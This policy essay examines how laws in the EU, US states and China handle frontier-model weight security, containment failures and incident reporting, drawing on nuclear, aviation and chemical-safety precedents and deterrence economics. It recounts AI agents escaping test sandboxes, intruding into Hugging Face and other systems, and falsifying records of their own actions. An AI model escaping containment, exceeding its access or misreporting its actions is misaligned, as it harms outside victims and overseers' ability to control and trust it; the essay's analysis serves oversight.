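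A Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, defines what "adequate" means. A signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, including at least non-state outsiders and its own insiders. It must then take measures that meet the goal. The code lists measures such as keeping a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypting them in storage, restricting access to them, and bringing in outside reviewers, but a company may substitute others that achieve the same result. The code counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat. It also exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download, which is sensible because the hazard from a stolen model shrinks as publicly available models improve.

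The code therefore combines a goal with a list of controls, but it gives the company considerable freedom in choosing the goal. An earlier draft set RAND's level three as the minimum, but the final version dropped that requirement. METR (2025), the research group that later studied the Hugging Face transcripts, published a sample company framework drawn mainly from the code and warned that it did not believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A developer could presumably write a similar framework and still be badly protected.

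American state law requires less. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, obliges large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but sets no minimum standard for security. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois will also require an annual independent audit from 2028, and is the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

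*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. This fairly describes the state laws, though Article 55 does use the word "adequate". ARI adds that in the past two years each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them. When a company's own promises are the legal standard, it can lower the standard by promising less. It also has a reason to promise little from the start, since ambitious promises are easier to break.

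California nearly adopted a stronger rule in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to install administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access to a covered model, and against its misuse or unsafe modification. The protections had to be "appropriate in light of the risks", including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for patient, well-resourced intruders who often work for states. Developers would have needed the protections in place before training began, so the duty would have covered a model's whole life.

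The clause required appropriate protections but no guarantee that they would work, so a developer that had taken suitable precautions and lost its weights anyway would have had a defence. Critics still objected that no company can keep such intruders out, and that the bill would blame developers for flaws in software they had bought from others. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how they were used. SB 53 followed a year later without the clause. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills have stalled and those that mirror what companies already do have become law.

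### When the attacker is a state

Critics of SB 1047 were right that a determined state can get into almost any network. Russian intelligence entered the networks of several US government departments in 2020 through a tampered software update. The Stuxnet attack damaged Iranian centrifuges controlled by computers that had no internet connection. If governments cannot protect their own secrets from such attackers, it seems unreasonable to fine a company for failing to protect its model weights from them.

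However, a company hacked by a state may still have been careless. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a string of errors at Microsoft. A sensible standard would depend less on who carried out an attack than on what the attack required. A company would fail it by leaving a weakness that an amateur could have found, even if a foreign spy was the one who exploited it.

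Nuclear regulators set the required level of security with a design basis threat, a description of the attacker that an operator must be able to withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public version describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, may work in several teams, and may have help from a knowledgeable insider. It also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The commission keeps the details secret. A mock attack force tests the guards at each nuclear power station at least once every three years, so the regulator doesn't have to rely on the operator's written plan alone.

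Under a companion rule adopted in 1967, American reactor operators do not have to design their plants against attack by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The rule came out of a dispute over a planned power station at Turkey Point in Florida, where an objector, Paul Siegel, wanted protection against attack from Cuba. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968, accepting that the regulator could leave such attacks to the armed forces. The operator is therefore responsible for defending against terrorists and the government for defending against enemy states, although it is sometimes hard to decide which category an attacker belongs to.

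AI developers have begun to decide for themselves which attackers their security should stop. When Anthropic introduced stronger security for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it said the measures were meant to stop most criminals and hacktivists but not the most sophisticated state operations. A regulator could make that decision instead. It might, for example, require every frontier developer to withstand RAND's level-three attacker. After a theft, it would investigate whether the thief had needed more than level-three means, and the developer would pay a penalty if the thief had not. The regulator could require protection against a stronger attacker for a more capable model.

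The nuclear division of labour doesn't fully apply to AI developers, though. An attack on an American reactor by a foreign state would probably start a war, so the armed forces deter it even when no soldiers are near the plant. Copying a model's weights is espionage, which states routinely carry out in peacetime and mostly get away with. Leaving state attackers to the government would therefore mean that nobody was defending against them, unless the government took active steps such as passing on intelligence about planned intrusions, vetting key staff or helping to build the defences.

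Some models may also be too dangerous for any company to hold at the level of security it can reach. Under pathogen rules, a laboratory without the highest level of containment may not grow Ebola virus. The same principle would forbid a developer to train or keep a model it could not protect. That would be far more burdensome than any fine, and it would require a reliable hazard scale, which AI doesn't have yet.

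Containment failures need a separate design basis threat, because the attacker is the model being tested. A developer would have to show that its sandbox could hold the model with the model's safeguards reduced, for as long as the test required and with as many copies running. The developer could not claim an enemy-state exception, because it chooses which model to test and can run fewer copies.

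### Whether the recent failures were ordinary lapses

Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, thinks much of the public discussion of the Hugging Face intrusion drew the wrong lesson by dwelling on how clever the models were, and that self-serving hype about rogue AI pushes regulators towards the wrong remedies. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, makes a similar argument about the testing failures at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Thallam blames faulty test environments, not models outsmarting their keepers, and argues that security standards that have existed for years could have prevented the failures. The remedy is therefore the same whether or not the newest models are as dangerous as their makers say.

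A basic check for a live internet connection would have prevented Anthropic's intrusions. OpenAI restarted its tests with its monitoring tools switched off, before it understood the earlier escape. Other industries that handle sensitive systems separate networks, review changes before they go live and follow up alarms as standard practice.

The agents' skill still mattered, since a single buggy program could never have coordinated an attack as they did. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* stresses that the agents got out "despite existing controls" and concludes that the whole industry needs stronger standards. A company has an obvious interest in describing its own failure as a problem for the industry, but it can be both. Ordinary controls would probably have stopped or shortened the July attack, and a more capable model may get through controls that work today.

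If Thallam and Klonick are right, a legislature can set a minimum standard before there is a science of AI containment. It could start with established rules on network separation and credentials, and apply them to test environments as well as to systems that hold customers' data. Fines would also be easier to justify, because a developer could hardly argue that it had no notice of rules that banks and hospitals already follow. Thallam makes a more modest proposal, suggesting that Congress could set up an incident-reporting regime. Reports would show which controls keep failing, but a company that already knows its monitoring is switched off would not learn of the problem from them.

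Such a minimum standard should also apply beyond frontier developers. OpenAI's paper says governments should require the services that host and run models, and the businesses that build products on them, to secure the systems they control. That would cover suppliers such as Fireworks AI.

### Who would set and inspect the standard in the United States

No federal statute sets a security standard for frontier models. In August 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing them, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the following month that the administration had not published it. Proposals in Congress differ mainly in who would write the standard and who would check compliance.

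Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for governing frontier AI in October. Under them, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, would set measurable rules for systems capable of catastrophic harm. The rules would have to address agents "escaping secure testing environments", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Government experts and outside groups would test models continuously, and no covered model could be sold or released for public use until an independent audit had confirmed that it met the standard.

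That last check would come too late for a containment failure. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was unreleased, so a developer could have run the same test in the same sandbox long before any auditor arrived. Continuous testing might catch the problem if it covers the company's own test systems as well as its models. The framework is not yet a bill. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that a committee aide left the method of enforcement to later negotiations.

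The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, relies more on private parties. Developers above a training threshold of 10^26 operations would have to publish information about their models and report incidents. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill. A third class, "very large" developers, would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by an under secretary of commerce. This organisation would assess whether the company's framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

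This is a goal-based standard, closer to a Seveso safety report than to a list of required security measures. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes the "storage" of a model among the activities that can create the risk, so badly guarded weights would fall within the definition. The standard's weak point is the word "acceptable". If licensed assessors interpret it differently, developers will have a reason to look for the most lenient one, as companies have been known to do with auditors. A common scale for judging what is acceptable would limit that.

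*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned November paper, proposes such a scale. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. They would base the levels on the department's categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to test them against real incidents and publish them.

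Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they already do at large banks and nuclear power stations. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check that safeguards match each model's risk and protect the model from theft. An examiner in the building in early July might have asked why OpenAI was restarting its tests. But an official close to a site can still misjudge a risk, as Pirbright's licensing official did when he trusted a stopgap. Examiners would need the technical knowledge to challenge the company's engineers and the authority to stop a test, but the paper doesn't spell out that authority. Its section on penalties deals with AI for military and intelligence work, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored an examiner's findings about a commercial model.

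Senators have also discussed a lighter arrangement in which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would be quick to enact, but the FTC ran into trouble over the word "reasonable" in the LabMD case, so the secretary would soon need to publish guidance on what it means.

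All of these plans need people who can judge a frontier developer's security, and few such people work outside the developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law for relying on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. The same objection applies with some force to Cantwell's audits and the FRONTIER Act's verification organisations, and a six-month deadline for a complete hazard scale looks optimistic. But auditors can already check basic security controls, such as whether a sandbox can reach the internet, so a law could require those controls first and add the graded levels as evaluation methods improve.

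Congress would also have to decide whether federal rules should replace state law. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework is worth having only if it does, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, set by the government and not the companies. For security, the case for one national rule is fairly good, since a developer can't guard the same weights differently in each state. The case is much weaker if the national rule requires less than the companies have already promised.

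Cantwell's approach has better prospects than it did in October. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with a 56–44 majority in the Senate. She could chair the Commerce Committee again in January, but the president, whose administration has so far preferred voluntary testing, would still have to sign any bill.

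## Reporting a breach and investigating it

An audit shows a regulator how good a developer's security was at the time. Real failures reveal more, but often only the developer knows they have happened. The reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois are meant to make sure regulators find out too. All three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which is much narrower than the name suggests.

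### What the state laws make reportable

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. (The threshold is the same as in the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.)
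3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires. New York allows 72 hours, and reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours and requires reports to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In all three states, the developer has 24 hours to alert the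 police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The report can be very short. California and Illinois ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, and from 2027 its emergency office will publish an anonymised annual summary. Members of the public can also file reports with that office, so the victim of an escaped agent could presumably notify the state directly.

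### Stolen weights and no known victim

Suppose a developer discovers that three weeks ago an intruder copied the weights of its most capable model, which is close to the worst security failure an AI company can have. The developer doesn't know who the intruder was, and nobody has reported an injury.

None of the three state laws would require a report. The clause on stolen weights applies only once someone has died or been hurt, and even then the developer may never learn that its model contributed. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

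Besides imposing a security duty, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A developer could argue that copying files harms no property, since the originals are still there.

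The EU's Code of Practice is much clearer. Companies that sign it must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. They have ten days to report a death and two to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidelines also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that this guidance isn't binding. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could therefore contest the duty to report.

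Ordinary data-breach laws may not require a company to tell anyone that it has lost a frontier model, if no customer data was lost with it. These laws generally require a company to notify the people affected when someone acquires listed types of personal information, such as Social Security numbers or bank details. Gold (2026), in *A new day has dawned*, notes that copied weights contain no such information in any recognisable legal sense.

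Under rules in force since November 2025, China grades cybersecurity incidents at four levels, based partly on how many people's personal data leaked and on the direct economic loss. An incident rises above the lowest level at one million people or 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and reaches the highest at 100 million people or 100 million yuan. Operators must report every incident above the lowest level. Most have four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator, while operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report. They can send the basic facts first and add the cause later.

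The theft of model weights is hard to grade by the personal data exposed or the money lost, because the owner still has the model and the loss depends on what the thief does with it. The Chinese rules also grade incidents by the threat that stolen data pose to national security, so officials could apply that criterion to the theft of a powerful model before anyone had been hurt.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Copied weights, no known injury |
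|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Not reportable |
| New York (from 2027) | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Not reportable |
| Illinois (from 2027) | 72 hours | Emergency agency and attorney general | Not reportable |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | AI Office | Doubtful |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | AI Office | Reportable |
| Data-breach laws | Varies | Usually regulators and the people affected | Only if personal data went too |
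| China | 4 hours for most operators | Provincial internet regulator | Probably, if it threatens national security |

American law is weakest in the first days after a theft, when a report would be most useful. Other developers could look for the same intruder in their own systems, and the government could try to find the stolen copy before the thief passes it on. It is probably too late for either once somebody has been injured.

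### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion

The clause on deception gives a containment failure a better chance of falling under the state laws. Arnold and Llerena examined it in July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the intrusion, and concluded that the intrusion arguably fell outside it. They thought the exception for tests probably didn't apply, since OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knew if they had tried to hide what they were doing. The hardest requirement to meet was "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the harm had been slight and almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes its mistakes more dangerous.

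The evidence of deception is now much stronger. Greenblatt reports that the agents researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI would now find it hard to deny that deception took place. The question of catastrophic risk is still open, and a developer with good lawyers could dispute it for a long time.

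On 10 August, sixteen days before the investigators published this evidence, a senior official at California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. The official may have been right about the law, but a rule that depends on whether a model deceived its maker is very hard to apply before anyone has investigated. Arnold and Llerena object that, under the state laws, a developer must already know things that are likely to emerge only through the reporting process.

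They would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm has followed, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. A simple notice would be enough at first if a full report would interfere with the emergency work. This seems right to me, particularly for stolen weights, where the developer may at first know only that a copy exists.

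OpenAI reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the act required the report but that future incidents may not be reportable. Fischer and Presta doubt that the act's definition of a reportable incident covered even this one. The disagreement is understandable because the definition depends on particular kinds of harm. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, which a regulator might call serious harm to property. That argument would be much harder to make if an agent escaped, looked around another company's network and left everything intact.

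OpenAI's reporting has been uneven. It filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a German wiki, although Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found no harm in the act's list that clearly fitted. It filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, as the Commission confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). When the threshold is this unclear, the company largely decides for itself what to report to the regulator.

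The AI Office can at least ask further questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. Fischer and Presta write that the Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is also investigating Anthropic. Arnold and Llerena want American agencies to have investigative powers too, since a date and a short statement would not have explained why OpenAI's sandbox failed.

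### Counting what escaped

The Seveso directive defines a major accident as one that leads to serious danger to health or the environment, whether immediate or delayed. After an operator reports one, the national authorities must notify the European Commission if it meets any of a list of criteria, such as a death, at least €2 million of damage inside the site, or at least €500,000 of damage outside it.

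Another criterion does not require any harm. The authorities must notify the Commission of any fire, explosion or accidental discharge that involves at least 5 per cent of the quantity that puts a site in the upper tier. For chlorine, that threshold is 1.25 tonnes, so they must report a leak of that size even if the wind carries the gas out to sea.

An AI law could similarly require developers to report certain events, whatever their consequences. These could include the unauthorised copying of a covered model's complete weights and an unauthorised action by a developer's agent on an outsider's computer. A developer can often confirm either event within hours of noticing it, without having to predict a catastrophe.

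Under Seveso, national authorities should also notify the Commission of near misses of particular technical interest for preventing accidents. British workplace law goes further for biological agents likely to cause severe human illness, requiring employers to report any incident that "could have resulted" in their escape. A comparable rule for sandboxes would have made the unauthorised internet access of 26 May reportable, six weeks before OpenAI's agents began trying to reach Hugging Face. OpenAI's security staff might still have missed its significance, but someone outside the company would have had a chance to ask about it.

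Hennis finds that the EU's Code requires signatories to take near misses into account when they identify risks, and that near misses can oblige a signatory to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. However, the formal duty to report covers only serious incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.

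Agents often try forbidden things, so a regulator that received reports on every blocked attempt would soon stop reading them. A sensible rule would have developers report at once when an agent gets through a barrier, and send counts of failed attempts every few months. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic and aggregated reports for much the same reason.

### Investigators who cannot punish

A company's report contains what the company has understood so far, and after a serious accident an outside investigator usually has to work out the rest. Several industries give that job to a body that cannot issue fines, on the reasoning that engineers will talk more openly about a mistake if the investigator isn't also preparing a case against them.

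Investigators from the US Chemical Safety Board can enter a plant, demand documents and compel testimony. The board then publishes a report on the causes, with recommendations that nobody is obliged to follow. Federal law bars claimants from using the board's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Other agencies investigate separately to decide whether the company broke the rules.

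The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has a similar position in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the rules. After a crash, the NTSB lets the airline and the aircraft's manufacturer join the fact-finding as "parties", because they know the aircraft best. It keeps out their lawyers and insurers, and it alone decides the probable cause. Courts cannot admit the board's report in a damages claim, but they can admit its investigators' factual reports, so injured people can still use that evidence. If the accident looks like a deliberate crime, the FBI takes the lead. Under the same division for AI, the FBI would lead the investigation if an outsider stole model weights, and the safety board would investigate containment failures.

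Aviation also has a channel for reporting near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake a few weeks before and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the collection of reports to NASA, which had no such power.

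NASA removes names from the reports before it shares what it learns. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI could take reports from individual researchers as well as companies. A confidential report from someone on the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in May could have reached people who had seen something similar elsewhere.

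The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major hacks in the United States and wrote the critical 2024 report on Microsoft. President Biden created it by executive order, with members from government and industry, and it had no power to compel evidence. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all its members while they were examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against American telephone companies. Congress created the Chemical Safety Board and the NTSB by statute, which makes them harder to abolish, though the White House asked Congress to close the Chemical Safety Board in 2025. A board for AI incidents would also need to be created by statute, with the power to require companies to hand over their logs.

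### How independent the Hugging Face investigation was

Without such a board, the closest thing to an accident investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion was the work METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI's invitation. They had unusually good access to the agents' records. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and the transcripts they received included the agents' unedited reasoning. When they complained that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more.

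OpenAI, however, set the limits of the investigation. It restricted the review to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first escape in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response, so the researchers could explain what the agents had done but not why managers had let the tests resume.

The researchers took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The researchers kept the right to describe these terms, and they say OpenAI made no unacknowledged cuts that mattered to their conclusions.

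The researchers write in a footnote to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version argues that the inquiry was not independent, because the groups that conducted it depend on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. The footnote partly supports this objection. Any investigator who needs the company's permission would probably face the same problem.

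OpenAI also had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate its key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. But METR and Redwood did not see that report before it was published, and checking it was not part of their job. METR has called for a more thorough investigation process, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and would specify which data developers must preserve. Regulators already require airliners to carry flight recorders, but the Hugging Face researchers had to work with whatever data OpenAI had kept.

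An AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board could let the developer's engineers help investigate a breach, as airlines help investigate crashes, because few outsiders would understand the systems quickly enough on their own. The board would still choose the period to examine, the questions to ask and the wording of the report.

### Whether fines make companies keep quiet

Critics of fines argue that a company that expects to pay for a breach will hide it, leaving the government worse informed than if it had never threatened a fine. This is a real risk, but its size depends on how the law treats companies that report breaches compared with those that don't. Giving investigators no power to punish solves only part of this problem, because another agency can usually punish the company.

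The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the condition in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A company that reports pays a certain fine. A company that hides the breach pays a larger fine, but only if the authorities find out. Reporting is the cheaper choice as long as

fine for those who report ≤ chance of detection × fine for those who hide.

If the authorities have a 20 per cent chance of discovering a hidden breach, and the fine for hiding it is $100 million, hiding it costs the company $20 million on average. A company that cares only about money will therefore report a breach only if the fine for a reported breach is no more than $20 million. A reduced fine just below that level hardly weakens the incentive to prevent breaches, because a company with a breach could expect to lose about $20 million anyway. Reporting also saves the government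 the cost of looking for the breach and lets it start limiting the damage sooner.

The simple version leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and bad press, which follow once a breach becomes public, whoever reveals it. Suppose they would cost $15 million. Silence then costs 20 per cent of $115 million, or $23 million on average. A company that reports loses the $15 million for certain, so its fine must be no more than $8 million for reporting to be worthwhile. If the publicity would cost $25 million, reporting would cost as much as silence even with no fine. This is a good argument for keeping the first report confidential, as California does, though confidentiality also delays warnings to the public.

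The chance of detection varies between kinds of breach. When an agent breaks into another company, the victim may well notice, as Hugging Face did. When a thief copies weights, there may be no outside victim to report it. If a hidden theft has a 2 per cent chance of discovery and carries a $100 million fine, the expected fine is $2 million. The fine for a reported theft can be no higher than that without giving the developer a reason to hide it. Larger penalties for concealment would raise this limit, and so would protection for whistleblowers, which SB 53 provides for staff who work on critical safety risks. If whistleblowers raised the chance of detection to 50 per cent, the fine for a reported theft could be as high as $50 million.

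New York and Illinois set their maximum penalty for a first failure to report at $1 million. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine for staying silent would be at most $200,000, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. China's rules follow the model more closely. Officials may reduce or waive punishment for an operator that took reasonable precautions and reported on time, and they must punish more heavily when concealment leads to serious harm. GovAI recommends trials of safe harbours to protect companies that report early and candidly. The EU's Code includes a milder reassurance that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

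Kaplow and Shavell's condition treats the company as a single decision-maker, but a manager usually decides whether to report, and that manager's interests may differ from the company's. In November 2016 hackers told Uber they had taken data on 57 million passengers and drivers. The FTC was investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Joseph Sullivan, the chief security officer, had testified to the agency days before. Under Sullivan's direction, Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data.

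Uber kept the breach secret for a year, until a new chief executive disclosed it. The company paid $148 million to settle with the states. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. A lower corporate fine for honest reporting might not have changed Sullivan's mind, since a second breach in the middle of an investigation was embarrassing for him personally, but the prospect of a criminal record might have. After the case, some security officers worried that they would take the blame for their superiors' decisions. A law that required the chief executive to sign each report, or the decision not to make one, would partly address that concern.

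A company must also know about a breach before it can choose between reporting and hiding it. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) reported the incident after Anthropic disclosed it. The tip was marked as spam and did little damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A reduced fine for reporting does not shorten the part of such a delay that comes before the company notices the breach.

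Other delays began after a breach was discovered. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings without waiting for its internal investigation to finish. A 72-hour deadline for a brief first notice would deal with that kind of delay, if the law covered the incident.

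Slow detection needs a different rule, because the American deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident or learns enough to believe that one has occurred. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time than one with good monitoring. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing. It also quotes an expert who suspects that the cost would fall hardest on OpenAI's smaller competitors. That may be so, but without a duty to monitor, the cheapest way for a developer to comply with a reporting law is to not look for incidents.

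## Fines and criminal penalties

California, New York and Illinois cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, whether the developer hid an incident or broke its own safety framework. Whether that is too low depends on how much the violation saved the developer and how likely anyone was to find out.

### How large a fine has to be

Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated a penalty as a price that offenders pay only some of the time. If a regulator catches one lapse in ten, the fine for that one has to make up for the other nine. The calculation can start from the harm done to other people:

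fine = harm ÷ probability of being caught

Or it can start from what the offender gained:

fine > gain from the lapse ÷ probability of being caught

Suppose a developer saves $50 million by skipping security work, and the authorities have a 10 per cent chance of discovering this. The fine must exceed $500 million to make skipping the work unprofitable on average. If fines are capped at $1 million, the expected fine is at most $100,000, and the developer still gains at least $49.9 million on average. Better detection would not solve this problem, because even a developer that was certain to be caught would gain at least $49 million.

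The two formulas give different answers when security costs more than the harm it prevents. If the skipped work would have spared outsiders only $20 million of harm, the harm-based fine is $200 million and the expected cost is $20 million. The developer will skip the work, and many economists would say it should, since the money does more good elsewhere. That reasoning needs a believable figure for the harm, which nobody has for stolen weights. A developer's savings from leaving its monitoring team half staffed are much easier to work out. The US Environmental Protection Agency already uses a computer model to estimate what polluters save by delaying or avoiding required spending, and its penalty policy aims to take back at least that much.

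The probability is partly a guess. A developer also has its own reasons to guard its weights, since competitors would like to have them, so the fine has to account only for the risk to other people. Even so, no plausible adjustment would reduce $500 million to $1 million.

The size of the fine needed also depends on when the authorities step in. Suppose they wait for a harmful breach, the skipped work has a 2 per cent chance of causing one, and they trace half of such breaches to the developer responsible. The chance of a fine falls to 1 per cent, and the fine needed to cancel out the $50 million saving rises to $5 billion. Few companies could pay that, and any amount beyond what a company can pay does not deter it. Much smaller fines can be enough if inspectors catch the lapse itself.

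### What the law allows now

The ceilings below come from laws with different purposes, but they show how differently legislatures have treated AI developers, data handlers and oil companies.

| Rules | Maximum fine | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A missing or deficient safety document, a false statement about risk, an unreported incident, or a breach of the developer's own framework |
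| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Much the same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Violations of the act, including its reporting and audit duties |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach of the rules for general-purpose models, or a failure to cooperate with the Commission |
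| GDPR, the EU's data-protection law | 2% of turnover or €10 million, or 4% or €20 million for the basic principles, whichever is higher | Poor security or late notification at the lower rate; unlawful handling of personal data at the higher |
| US workplace safety (2025 rates) | $16,550 per serious violation, $165,514 if wilful or repeated | Breaking a safety standard or the general duty to protect workers |
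| US oil spills (2010 rates) | $1,100 per barrel, $4,300 for gross negligence | Oil reaching protected waters |

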